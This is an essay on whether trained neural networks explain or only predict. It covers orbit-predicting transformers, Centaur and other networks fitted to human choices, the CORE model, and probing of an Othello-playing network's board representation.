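Researchers in the algorithmic culture treat the contents of the box as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on new data. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and anyone can follow its reasoning. A random forest takes a vote among many such trees, each grown with some randomness, and is hard to follow. On a test with letters of the alphabet, a single tree got 12.4 per cent wrong and a forest 3.4 per cent. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. He advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the method works.

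He also argued that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty, and typically many of the resulting equations have errors within 1 per cent of the best, despite suggesting that different variables matter. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. This is an objection to Chomsky's preference for simple models whenever the only evidence for a simple model is that it fits, and an equally strong objection to inferring nature's mechanism from a trained network, since another training run might have produced a different network.

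Norvig takes Chomsky to be criticising the algorithmic culture, which describes what happens without answering why. This seems right, though a later commentary, *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, finds that the boundary between the cultures is now very blurry. Norvig is less convincing when he likens Chomsky to the television presenter Bill O'Reilly, who said that nobody can explain the tides. Norvig points out that equations for the gravity of the sun and the moon do explain them, and leaves any further "why" to philosophy and religion. But Chomsky was asking for the equivalent of those equations for language.

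### A network that learned orbits

The first reader to comment on Liberman's article brought up Johannes Kepler, who derived his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' positions. One of these laws is that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later derived Kepler's laws from gravity, and his theory also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits would arrive at Newton's theory.

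They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. To make the data resemble text, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

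To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues devised an "inductive bias probe", which examines how a trained network generalises from a few examples of a new task. In one of their simpler cases, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and the tokens are its moves, "left", "stay" and "right". The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on 100 labelled sequences, and check how it labels others. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same trained network each time. If the network keeps track of the position, it should always give the same label to "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay", because both end at position 2. It should often give a different label to a sequence that ends at position 3.

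The probe gives two scores, one for treating the same position alike and one for telling different positions apart. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model does no better than an uninformative one. The table compares the transformer with an LSTM, an older design that updates an internal memory at each step.

| Network | Treats the same position alike | Tells different positions apart |
|---|---:|---:|
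| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Both trained networks always predicted legal moves, but the transformer made limited use of the walker's position in the new task. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the transformer grouped together positions with the same legal next moves. For example, the walker can go left, stay or go right from positions 2, 3 and 4, so a model can predict a legal next token without distinguishing between them. The transformer confused such positions more often than others, and networks trained on a board game showed the same tendency.

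For the orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine where each planet goes next. The researchers made 100 small data sets from simple functions of this state and trained the network on each. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

They then gave it the true force of gravity at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions, and none was Newton's law. In one formula the force depended only on the first mass,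 through cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and in another it depended only on the second.

The task was possible. When a simple method made predictions by looking up the two most similar known states, the same program recovered Newton's law from them all five times. But this method received the true masses, positions and velocities, whereas the network had to infer them from a series of positions. The five strange formulas may also exaggerate the network's inconsistency, since the program returns a formula however noisy the predictions are. The poor force predictions are stronger evidence that the network had not learned Newton's theory in a form it could use for a new purpose.

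### What it took to get from Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the transformer had failed, and changed three things.

Liu and colleagues began with the coordinates. Each of the 7,000 bins was about two million kilometres wide, and the network started with a random list of numbers for each one, with no indication that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. When they tried to read each bin's location from its list of numbers in the network that Vafa's team had released, their best readout had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate locations, the network could hardly calculate a planet's distance from the sun. Using fewer bins helped, but Liu and colleagues preferred to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points start out close together.

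Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. A network forecasting an orbit has to use its own predictions as input, so a small error in one position makes the next one worse. In Liu and colleagues' first attempts, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. They therefore added random noise to the earlier positions during training, while still training the network to predict the correct next position. The network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs, and with the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size they tried.

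Their last change was to the length of the network's memory. With 100 past positions available, a network can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. If it has only two, it needs something like Newton's method. For a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet circles a star at a distance of 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance produces an acceleration of 1. The planet is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). If it moved in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull reduces the first coordinate by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which puts the planet at (0.980, 0.199), the correct point on the circle to three decimal places. The network therefore has to account for the force to predict the third position from the first two.

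Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for this force and for the measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activity matches a given quantity. The table shows the R² of the best match.

| Positions the network could use | Force | Measurements of the ellipse |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

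The network with the short memory represented the force almost exactly, and the one with the long memory represented the ellipse. But the long-memory network predicted more accurately, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Someone who compared only prediction errors would therefore have chosen Kepler's method over Newton's.

This supports Chomsky's claim that a system can predict accurately without explaining, and shows how much theory the designers supplied. They built in the assumption that space is continuous and that the next position depends only on the last two, which is a substantial part of Newtonian mechanics, though they did not build in the inverse-square law. They also had to know that force was the quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that their network does not produce an equation.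 Their test was easier than Vafa's in one respect, because the star's pull at a given distance was the same in every system, so the network did not have to infer any masses.

Designers can supply more theory than this. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the next-token training but also trained the network to estimate each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The network's forecasts improved, even though it did not use these estimates when forecasting. The designers chose the conserved quantity and calculated the correct values themselves.

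### Swinging lamps on video

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) came closer to Chomsky's videotapes and found more physics in networks that had less help. They further trained six existing video generators on 5,206 computer-made videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They gave the networks the ceiling's movement but no equation of motion, and trained them only to match the videos. Before this training, none of the six could produce a normal swing.

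A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. The lamp takes 7.1 per cent longer per swing when released at 60 degrees than at 10 degrees. Most swings in the training videos were small, and the effect accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the squared movement. Five of the six networks still reproduced it when given the first two seconds of a swing. When given a single frame, only one network reproduced it, and it failed in one of its four runs. Another network, the second most accurate on the earthquake videos, left the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees.

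These results count against the idea that a network trained on video can only imitate the most common movements in it. But Li and colleagues showed each lamp from the side against a black background to keep perspective and clutter from interfering. Those conditions are closer to Galileo's experiments than to the view from an office window. They also knew the pendulum equation and designed a separate test for each part of it. They consider a law learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever form the law takes inside the network. By that standard, a child who can draw every swing correctly has learned the law of the pendulum, even without being able to write down the equation or explain where it comes from.

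### The Bitter Lesson

Many AI researchers think designers should supply as little theory as possible. Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, made the best-known case for this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI, general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of the subject. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Speech recognition also moved from methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract to statistical methods, and then to neural networks.

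Sutton described a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term and satisfies them. Progress then slows, and the breakthrough comes from a competing approach that scales up search and learning. He concluded that the contents of minds are far too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods a system needs to discover those contents itself.

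The orbit experiments partly support Sutton. The short memory that made the network more likely to represent forces also made its forecasts worse. But ordinary coordinates and noisy training improved the forecasts, and both came from people thinking about the problem. Sutton could reply that these are general techniques that would work for any continuous motion, and that with enough data a network might not need them.

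Chomsky could accept most of the essay, since he had already predicted that the computer at the window would beat the physicists. Sutton's examples show which methods win at chess and transcribe speech accurately, but not which ones explain how people play chess or understand speech. Sutton would need a further argument to conclude that nobody should look for such an explanation.

### Explaining a network by how it learned

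Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording made an argument of this kind in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, what it has learned is stored in millions of weights. They inferred that the code is much easier to understand than the trained network. They conjectured that brains are similar, so neuroscientists might make more progress by studying the rules of learning and development than by trying to describe the adult brain.

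Lillicrap and Kording argue that an engineer who knows a network's architecture, training data, learning rule and goal already has a short and exact account of where its abilities come from. On their view, critics of black-box training have been looking for the explanation in the wrong place. Skinner also explained an organism's behaviour by its history, but Lillicrap and Kording include the mechanism by which that history changes the learner.

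Chomsky discussed a similar kind of explanation with Katz, who had complained that mutation and natural selection can account for any trait and so explain very little. Chomsky answered that the account might still be true, and even the deepest one available, but that other laws limit what selection can produce. For example, a dividing cell forms spheres rather than cubes because of physics.

The orbit experiments suggest a comparable limit for learning rules. Liu and colleagues trained both of their networks by gradient descent on the same kind of orbits, yet one came to represent forces and the other ellipses. No one could have told which was which from the learning rule alone. A defender of Lillicrap and Kording can reasonably answer that the length of the memory is also part of the learning process, and that Liu and colleagues discovered a general fact about it. But they discovered it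 by examining the trained networks. Short training code therefore doesn't guarantee a short explanation of what the network will do, just as someone can know the rules of chess without knowing why a particular move wins.

### A proof that was not in the data

Systems produced by black-box training proved major open conjectures in 2026. One was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory. It implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider (November 2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that a proof-checking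 program has certified the proof and that human experts have worked through and understood it.

The model's proof of the conjecture refutes the claim that such systems can only approximate the data they learned from. Nobody had written a proof of the conjecture for the model to imitate, and a proof-checking program accepts an argument only if every step follows, so resembling textbook proofs is not enough. The proof also gives mathematicians a reason why the conjecture is true, which is the kind of explanation Chomsky wanted from science.

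However, the reason concerns quantum computers, not the intelligence that found it. When the Logic Theorist proved a theorem in the 1950s, Newell, Shaw and Simon could list the operations it had used to search for the proof. Mathematicians can check every line of the new proof without learning how the model produced it, or whether a person would have found it in the same way.

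## Networks fitted to human choices as theories of cognition

Chomsky imagined a computer that learned to predict the view from a window. Some psychologists have since trained networks to predict the choices people make in experiments. These networks often predict better than psychologists' theories do, but psychologists disagree about whether the networks explain anything.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known of these networks. The researchers first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. It includes gambles, memory tests and many "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines and learn from the payouts which is better. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text giving the instructions,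 what the person saw and chose, and what happened next.

They then fine-tuned an existing language model, Llama 3.1, by training it further on these texts. They left its 70 billion weights unchanged and trained a set of added weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They trained the model to predict the next token, but adjusted the added weights only for errors on tokens that recorded a person's response.

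Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. They scored each prediction by −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. A model that guesses between two options scores −ln(0.5), or 0.69. The table compares Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with existing cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task.

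| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 | Existing models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for the existing models. It beat them in all but one experiment.

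The other rows come from experiments outside Psych-101. In one, magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a treasure-hunting game. In another, people chose among three slot machines, although Centaur had been trained only on tasks with two or with more than three. A third tested logical reasoning, which Psych-101 did not include.

These comparisons are somewhat biased towards Centaur. Each existing model used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could pick up a person's habits from earlier choices in the session. For the task with three slot machines, the researchers took the existing model's parameters from an experiment with two, and that model scored 0.98, only slightly better than guessing (1.10). Even so, weak rival models alone are unlikely to explain Centaur's lead across so many experiments.

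Predicting a person's next choice from their real history is easier than producing a whole session of human-like choices. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur on its own, feeding its choices back to it. In one bandit task it earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Centaur's internal activity also predicted people's brain scans better after fine-tuning than before, though Binz and colleagues had fine-tuned it only on behaviour.

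### Tests by critics

In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, O'Grady (2025) reported that several cognitive scientists doubted whether Centaur accurately mimics human thinking. One was Jeffrey Bowers, co-author of the 2020 study of impossible languages that Chomsky cited. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur predicted people's accuracy in a digit-memory test better than an existing model did. Bowers (2025) varied the length of the lists and found that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, whereas most people manage about seven. It could also respond in a millisecond when asked to. The response time shows little, because a language model has no clock to time its responses by. The digit recall is more damaging, because it suggests that Centaur predicted people's mistakes without having the limited memory that causes them.

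In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues also complained that nobody had severely tested Centaur on the effects that help psychologists choose between theories. Musslick (2025) reports that the behaviour Centaur generates differs systematically from human data, despite its accurate predictions. Binz and colleagues had checked generated behaviour in only three kinds of experiment, so their good results may not be typical.

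Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses its instructions. For the four tasks on which it predicts people best, they removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. With the instructions removed or replaced, Centaur still predicted the participants' choices better than the existing models on all four tasks. With only the choices left, it did so on two.

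Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate answers. But its predictions were significantly worse after each of these changes, so it had made some use of the missing text. The instruction to answer J is also a questionable test, because the participant in the rest of the text was ignoring it, and a good model should predict that this would continue.

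In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur rules out too little. No serious theory of cognition allows memories to become easier to recall over time, or lets people learn long word lists better than short ones. Centaur could probably learn either pattern if the data contained it. Orr and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", and see a resemblance to American behaviourism.

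They also object that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. That figure includes Llama's original weights. Fine-tuning adjusted about 105 million weights, or roughly ten per choice, which is still far more than a cognitive model with a handful of parameters in total. Their objection to the task descriptions is easier to act on. Many participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly, while Centaur read a description, and Binz and colleagues had not tested whether people given the descriptions would choose in the same way.

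Binz and colleagues had partly conceded the point about theory by presenting Centaur in their article as a computational model that researchers should next translate into a unified theory. According to Orr and colleagues, an earlier version of the article made the stronger claim that Centaur already was a unified model of cognition.

### Smaller networks

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen language models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion weights, on Psych-101. Size made little difference for new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion weights matched Centaur once they gave it a larger set of added weights to train. The eight models they compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537, so all eight may have reached the same limit.

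Size mattered much more on eighteen experiments from outside the collection, where the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033. Only three of the fourteen did better there than the best model without training on human choices. Fitting a network to more participants in the same experiments therefore seems to do little to improve its predictions of how people will behave in different ones.

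Oh and Gobet also examined the charge that such models use shortcuts. They removed information from the texts of 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, if removing the instructions worsens a score from 0.50 to 0.53, R is 0.163/0.193, or about 0.84. They also found an average R of about 0.84 when they removed the instructions.

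| What the models could read | Average R |
|---|---:|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with vague phrases such as "a shape" for what people saw | −0.12 |
| Choices and a list of the options | −0.26 |

The models' predictions depended little on the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found for Centaur. But they depended heavily on what people saw and on the results of their choices, which counts against the idea that earlier choices alone are enough. A model that merely lacked information could still score 0 by guessing, so the negative values mean that the altered texts must have misled the models. Some of the loss may therefore come from the unfamiliar wording rather than the missing information.

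In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials. The models' predictions barely changed in a task where people judged unrelated sets of objects, but they did change in one where each offer depended on the previous answer, so the models had apparently learned when order matters.

Oh and Gobet do not call their models theories of cognition, because the models do not specify a mechanism. They recommend using the models to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any theory could reach when people's choices are partly random. They trust these estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

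### From a prediction to a theory

A theory's errors alone don't show what is wrong with it. Suppose a theory predicts that someone will probably choose A, and they choose B. The person may have chosen at random, or the theory may have missed something. If a well-trained network gave B a high probability, the theory has probably missed a pattern.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed a method called scientific regret minimisation in 2020. The researcher first trains a network on a great deal of behaviour to find out how much of it is predictable, then looks for a simple theory that predicts equally well by studying the cases where the network does better than the current theory. In one study of this general kind, researchers trained networks on 82.8 million moves in a four-in-a-row game and found systematic failures in a theory of how people search for good moves.

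Binz and colleagues tried the method with Centaur on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had given each product a positive or negative rating. DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason in writing, suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into equations, and the resulting model fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not nearly as well as Centaur.

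The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies.

For example, suppose that only the best expert likes product A, while the two least reliable experts like product B. Counting ratings gives A 1 point and B 2. The other strategy weights the experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from best to worst, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.375. If someone relies 30 per cent on counting and 70 per cent on the weighted ratings, A scores 1 and B scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.375, or about 0.86. That person leans towards A, whereas counting alone would favour B.

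The revised model matched Centaur on the Akaike information criterion, which measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters.

| Model | Akaike information criterion |
|---|---:|
| Count ratings, best expert breaks ties | 181.7 |
| Weighted average of both strategies | 71.7 |
| Centaur | 72.5 |

Unlike Centaur, the revised model is one a reader can understand in every part. The result also changed the psychological conclusion, since the original models had favoured a strategy that simply weights each expert by reliability. However, the researchers seem to have tested the revision on the same people whose choices had suggested it, so it needs a test on new participants.

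Joshua Peterson and colleagues used a much larger data set in 2021 to study risky choice. They collected people's decisions on about 13,000 problems, each a choice between two gambles. Many theories of such decisions calculate the value of a gamble as

V = π(p₁)u(x₁) + π(p₂)u(x₂) + …

where x₁ and x₂ are the possible amounts, p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities, u is how much an amount matters to the person, and π is how much weight they give a probability. Suppose someone can have £45 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of £100. If u is the square root of the amount and π leaves probabilities as they are, the certain £45 is worth 6.7 and the gamble only 5, so the person takes the £45 even though the gamble pays £50 on average.

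Peterson and colleagues let networks learn the functions from the data instead of choosing them by hand. Oh and Gobet report that the networks recovered the S-shaped u of prospect theory, in which each further pound gained or lost matters less than the one before. A less constrained network captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed, because the value people gave to a gamble depended on the alternative. Peterson and colleagues nearly matched that network's accuracy with a model that blends two versions of u and two of π, depending on the gambles. The four functions are easy to plot and understand, but a network still sets the blend.

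Another way to get a theory from a network is to make the network small enough to interpret. In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar published work on recurrent networks with only one to four units. (Ji-An and Mattar are also among Centaur's authors.) Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one trial to the next. On six tasks in which animals or people learned from rewards, these small networks often predicted an individual's choices better than classical models did, and about as well as much larger networks.

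A network with a single unit retains only one number from earlier trials, and researchers can plot how each outcome changes it. If a learner follows the delta rule with a learning speed of 0.2, a reward of 1 raises an expectation of 0 by 0.2, raises an expectation of 0.5 by 0.1, and leaves an expectation of 1 unchanged. These points lie on a straight line. If the plot for a trained network curves, the learning speed depends on the current expectation, and a theorist can write that into a new equation. Black-box training can lead to a theory this way, but only because the tasks are so simple, and four units are unlikely to be enough for a conversation.

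In a third approach, a language model writes the theory. Oh and Gobet describe a system by Milena Rmus and colleagues that produces cognitive models as short programs, which matched or beat both Centaur and the best models written by people. This approach fits the view of Newell, Shaw and Simon that a program could serve as a psychological theory.

### A small cognitive core

In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) went back to building psychology into the network. Their model, CORE, appeared in October 2026 and has 452,608 weights, over 100,000 times fewer than Centaur. They trained it only on transcripts of experiments.

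CORE turns each transcript into a string of speech sounds and passes it through six layers of memory. Each layer stores associations between cues and contents. For a single cue with a single stored value M, the update is

new M = αM + β(x − αM)

Here x is the new content, and αM is the faded memory, which serves as the prediction. α sets how much of the memory remains, and β sets how fast it changes. If α is 0.9, β is 0.5 and the memory starts at 0, an input of 1 raises it to 0.5. A second input of 1 raises it to 0.45 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.45), or 0.725. If α were 1 and β were constant, this would be the Rescorla-Wagner rule. In CORE, both α and β depend on the context.

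Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. On new sessions from the same experiments, it scored 0.44 per choice (lower is better), against 0.55 for an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers and 0.65 for Centaur. Centaur was trained on an older collection with different wording, so CORE's advantage over the transformer is better evidence for its design than its advantage over Centaur.

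They also let CORE generate behaviour and looked for effects that the original studies had reported in people. CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects, including all 11 on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgement, where people use knowledge from outside the laboratory. This partly meets Bowers's call for severe tests, though CORE had been trained on these same experiments. In one experiment, CORE also failed to show a sign of planning, which is unsurprising because it has no mechanism for planning.

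Binz and Schulz removed the principles one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows their totals divided by the number of test choices.

| Change to CORE | Increase in score per choice |
|---|---:|
| One layer instead of six | 0.165 |
| No forgetting | 0.023 |
| Ordinary tokens instead of speech sounds | 0.012 |
| Storing inputs instead of prediction errors | 0.007 |

Prediction error, probably the best-established psychological principle in the model, made the smallest difference. The stack of layers, which nearly all modern networks have, made by far the largest. It is therefore doubtful that the principles specific to psychology account for most of CORE's success.

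Some of CORE's internal quantities behave in recognisable ways. In most dimensions of the layer that Binz and Schulz examined, learning slowed down as a game went on, as it should when evidence accumulates. Memories also tended to last longer during a game and fade quickly at the start of the next one. But Binz and Schulz write that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not". No theory specifies how CORE determines what counts as a cue or how fast it learns at a given moment, because both depend on weights set by training.

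### What a match in behaviour shows

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) attributes to Centaur's makers the idea that reproducing people's behaviour is a sign of sharing the mechanisms of human cognition. Set out in steps, the reasoning would be:

1. If a network works the way people do, it will make the choices they make.
2. The network makes those choices.
3. So it works the way people do.

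A match in behaviour does not establish a match in mechanism, because systems that behave the same way can differ inside, as the two food dispensers did. Guest and Martin (2025) make this objection in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, which builds on a 2023 article in which they used formal logic to analyse how researchers reason from artificial networks to minds and brains.

In their later article, Guest and Martin distinguish two forms of connectionism, the view that intelligence emerges from many simple connected units. Classical connectionists, before about 2010, built networks to find out what their theories implied. James McClelland, one of these classical connectionists, warned that a good fit never shows that a model is the true explanation. Modern connectionists are more likely to treat prediction as the goal. Guest and Martin quote one who says that understanding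 a phenomenon means "first and foremost" being able to predict all the explainable variance.

The modern goal is close to Watson's, and its contrast with the earlier goal helps explain why admirers and critics of Centaur judge it so differently. But a network's date is only a rough guide to its purpose, since the tiny recurrent networks come from the later period and their makers wanted to understand the strategies behind the choices.

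The logical objection is also weaker against the more modest claim that a match in behaviour is evidence for a mechanism. Scientists rarely have deductive proof of a mechanism, and a match can support one if it would have been unlikely without that mechanism. Centaur's match was fairly likely either way, because a network of that size can learn almost any regular pattern. A match gives more support to a model that rules out many patterns.

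In *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, Frank and Goodman (2026) defend using AI systems as models of the mind. They emphasise that current systems are stimulus-computable, meaning they can work on much the same material as people do. For many older models, a psychologist had to describe each stimulus by hand, for instance by entering a picture as "large, red, round". The psychologist therefore supplied part of the explanation by deciding which features mattered, whereas a network that receives the picture itself has to find those features.

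Frank and Goodman set two conditions for treating a network as a theory of cognition: it should learn from about as much data as a person receives, and it should be tested with careful experiments. Centaur fails the first condition because Llama, the model it was built from, was trained on trillions of tokens before it was fine-tuned on any experiments. The language models in the BabyLM challenge come much closer to human amounts of data.

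*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* rejects this approach. It argues that producing human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, and so treats any model that appears in the near future as a "decoy". But Frank and Goodman do not need a complete copy of a mind. A model of how people learn words can be useful even if it resembles them in no other way.

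Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, including Frank, accept in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) that a good fit is not enough. They ask researchers to state which property of a model corresponds to which human measurement. For example, to predict how long people take over a puzzle, a researcher could use the model's uncertainty about the answer or the number of words it writes before answering. The two may give different results, so a claim that the model resembles people depends partly on this choice.

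They also recommend comparing models that differ in a known way. A match in a single model shows at most that a mechanism of that kind could produce the behaviour. If the match disappears when researchers remove one component, that is evidence that the component matters to the model, but claims about people need separate evidence. Binz and Schulz found that CORE predicts choices better with forgetting than without it, but this does not establish that human memories fade according to CORE's equation.

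## What has been found by looking inside trained networks

Binz and Schulz learned which parts of CORE mattered by removing them one at a time. Researchers can examine a trained network in much finer detail, because a computer holds every weight and all the activity the weights produce. They can read any of these numbers while the network works on a problem, change some of them, and run the problem again. Skinner could not do this with a rat's brain. Interpretability research uses this access to explain how a trained network works.

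A probe is a small separate program that learns to read some fact from the network's activity. If it succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers intervene by changing the activity and checking whether the output changes as expected. Circuit tracing follows one computation through the network, from the input to the output.

### A network trained on Othello moves

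In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of the moves so far therefore shows which squares are occupied, but a reader has to work out each disc's current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each square was a token, and the model learned only to predict the next move, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible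 opening moves. This copy's top choice was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

The network might have managed this with a large collection of rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. To check, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Some probes were linear, taking weighted sums as in the orbit experiments, and others were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of their own. The table shows the lowest error rate for each type of probe across the network's eight layers.

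| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Probes do better even on an untrained network, because its activity preserves some information about the moves. Training the network lowered the nonlinear probe's error from about 25 per cent to under 2 per cent, and this drop is the evidence that the network represents the board.

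The poor results of the linear probes were a puzzle, since a nonlinear probe can do some of the calculation itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) solved it by changing the question. The network does not record discs as black or white. It records whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. Let a be 1 for that player's own disc and −1 for an opponent's, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then

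colour = a × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of a and t equals their product, for the same reason that a single-layer network cannot learn that a light and a tone each predict food but not both together. A probe for "mine" or "yours" needs only a, and linear probes can read it. The first team had been looking for a distinction natural to someone watching the game, whereas the network had one that suits the prediction of moves.

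### Changing the board

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical account of this research, illustrates it with a story about someone playing Othello who keeps hearing calls that nearly always name legal moves. The player then finds two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches the board. The seeds could be a by-product of the caller's method, but if the player moves one and the next call fits the altered grid, the caller must be using them.

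Li and colleagues did the equivalent with their network. They picked a square and adjusted the network's activity, but not its weights, until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They had to repeat the adjustment in later layers because those layers otherwise partly restored the original board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed three moves and only two were among the network's top three, they counted two errors, one for the illegal move in the top three and one for the legal move missing from it.

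In 1,000 positions that could arise in a real game, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. In another 1,000 positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions could not have appeared in training, so the network had apparently learned something general about how the discs on a board determine the legal moves.

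This goes further than the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which shows that a capable agent's choices encode a model of its world but not that the agent uses one. It also gives a fairly clear case of a cognitive map in Tolman's sense, produced only by error correction on strings of tokens. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used a different method, comparing what seven types of language model learned from Othello games, and presents the results as more direct evidence that such models represent the board.

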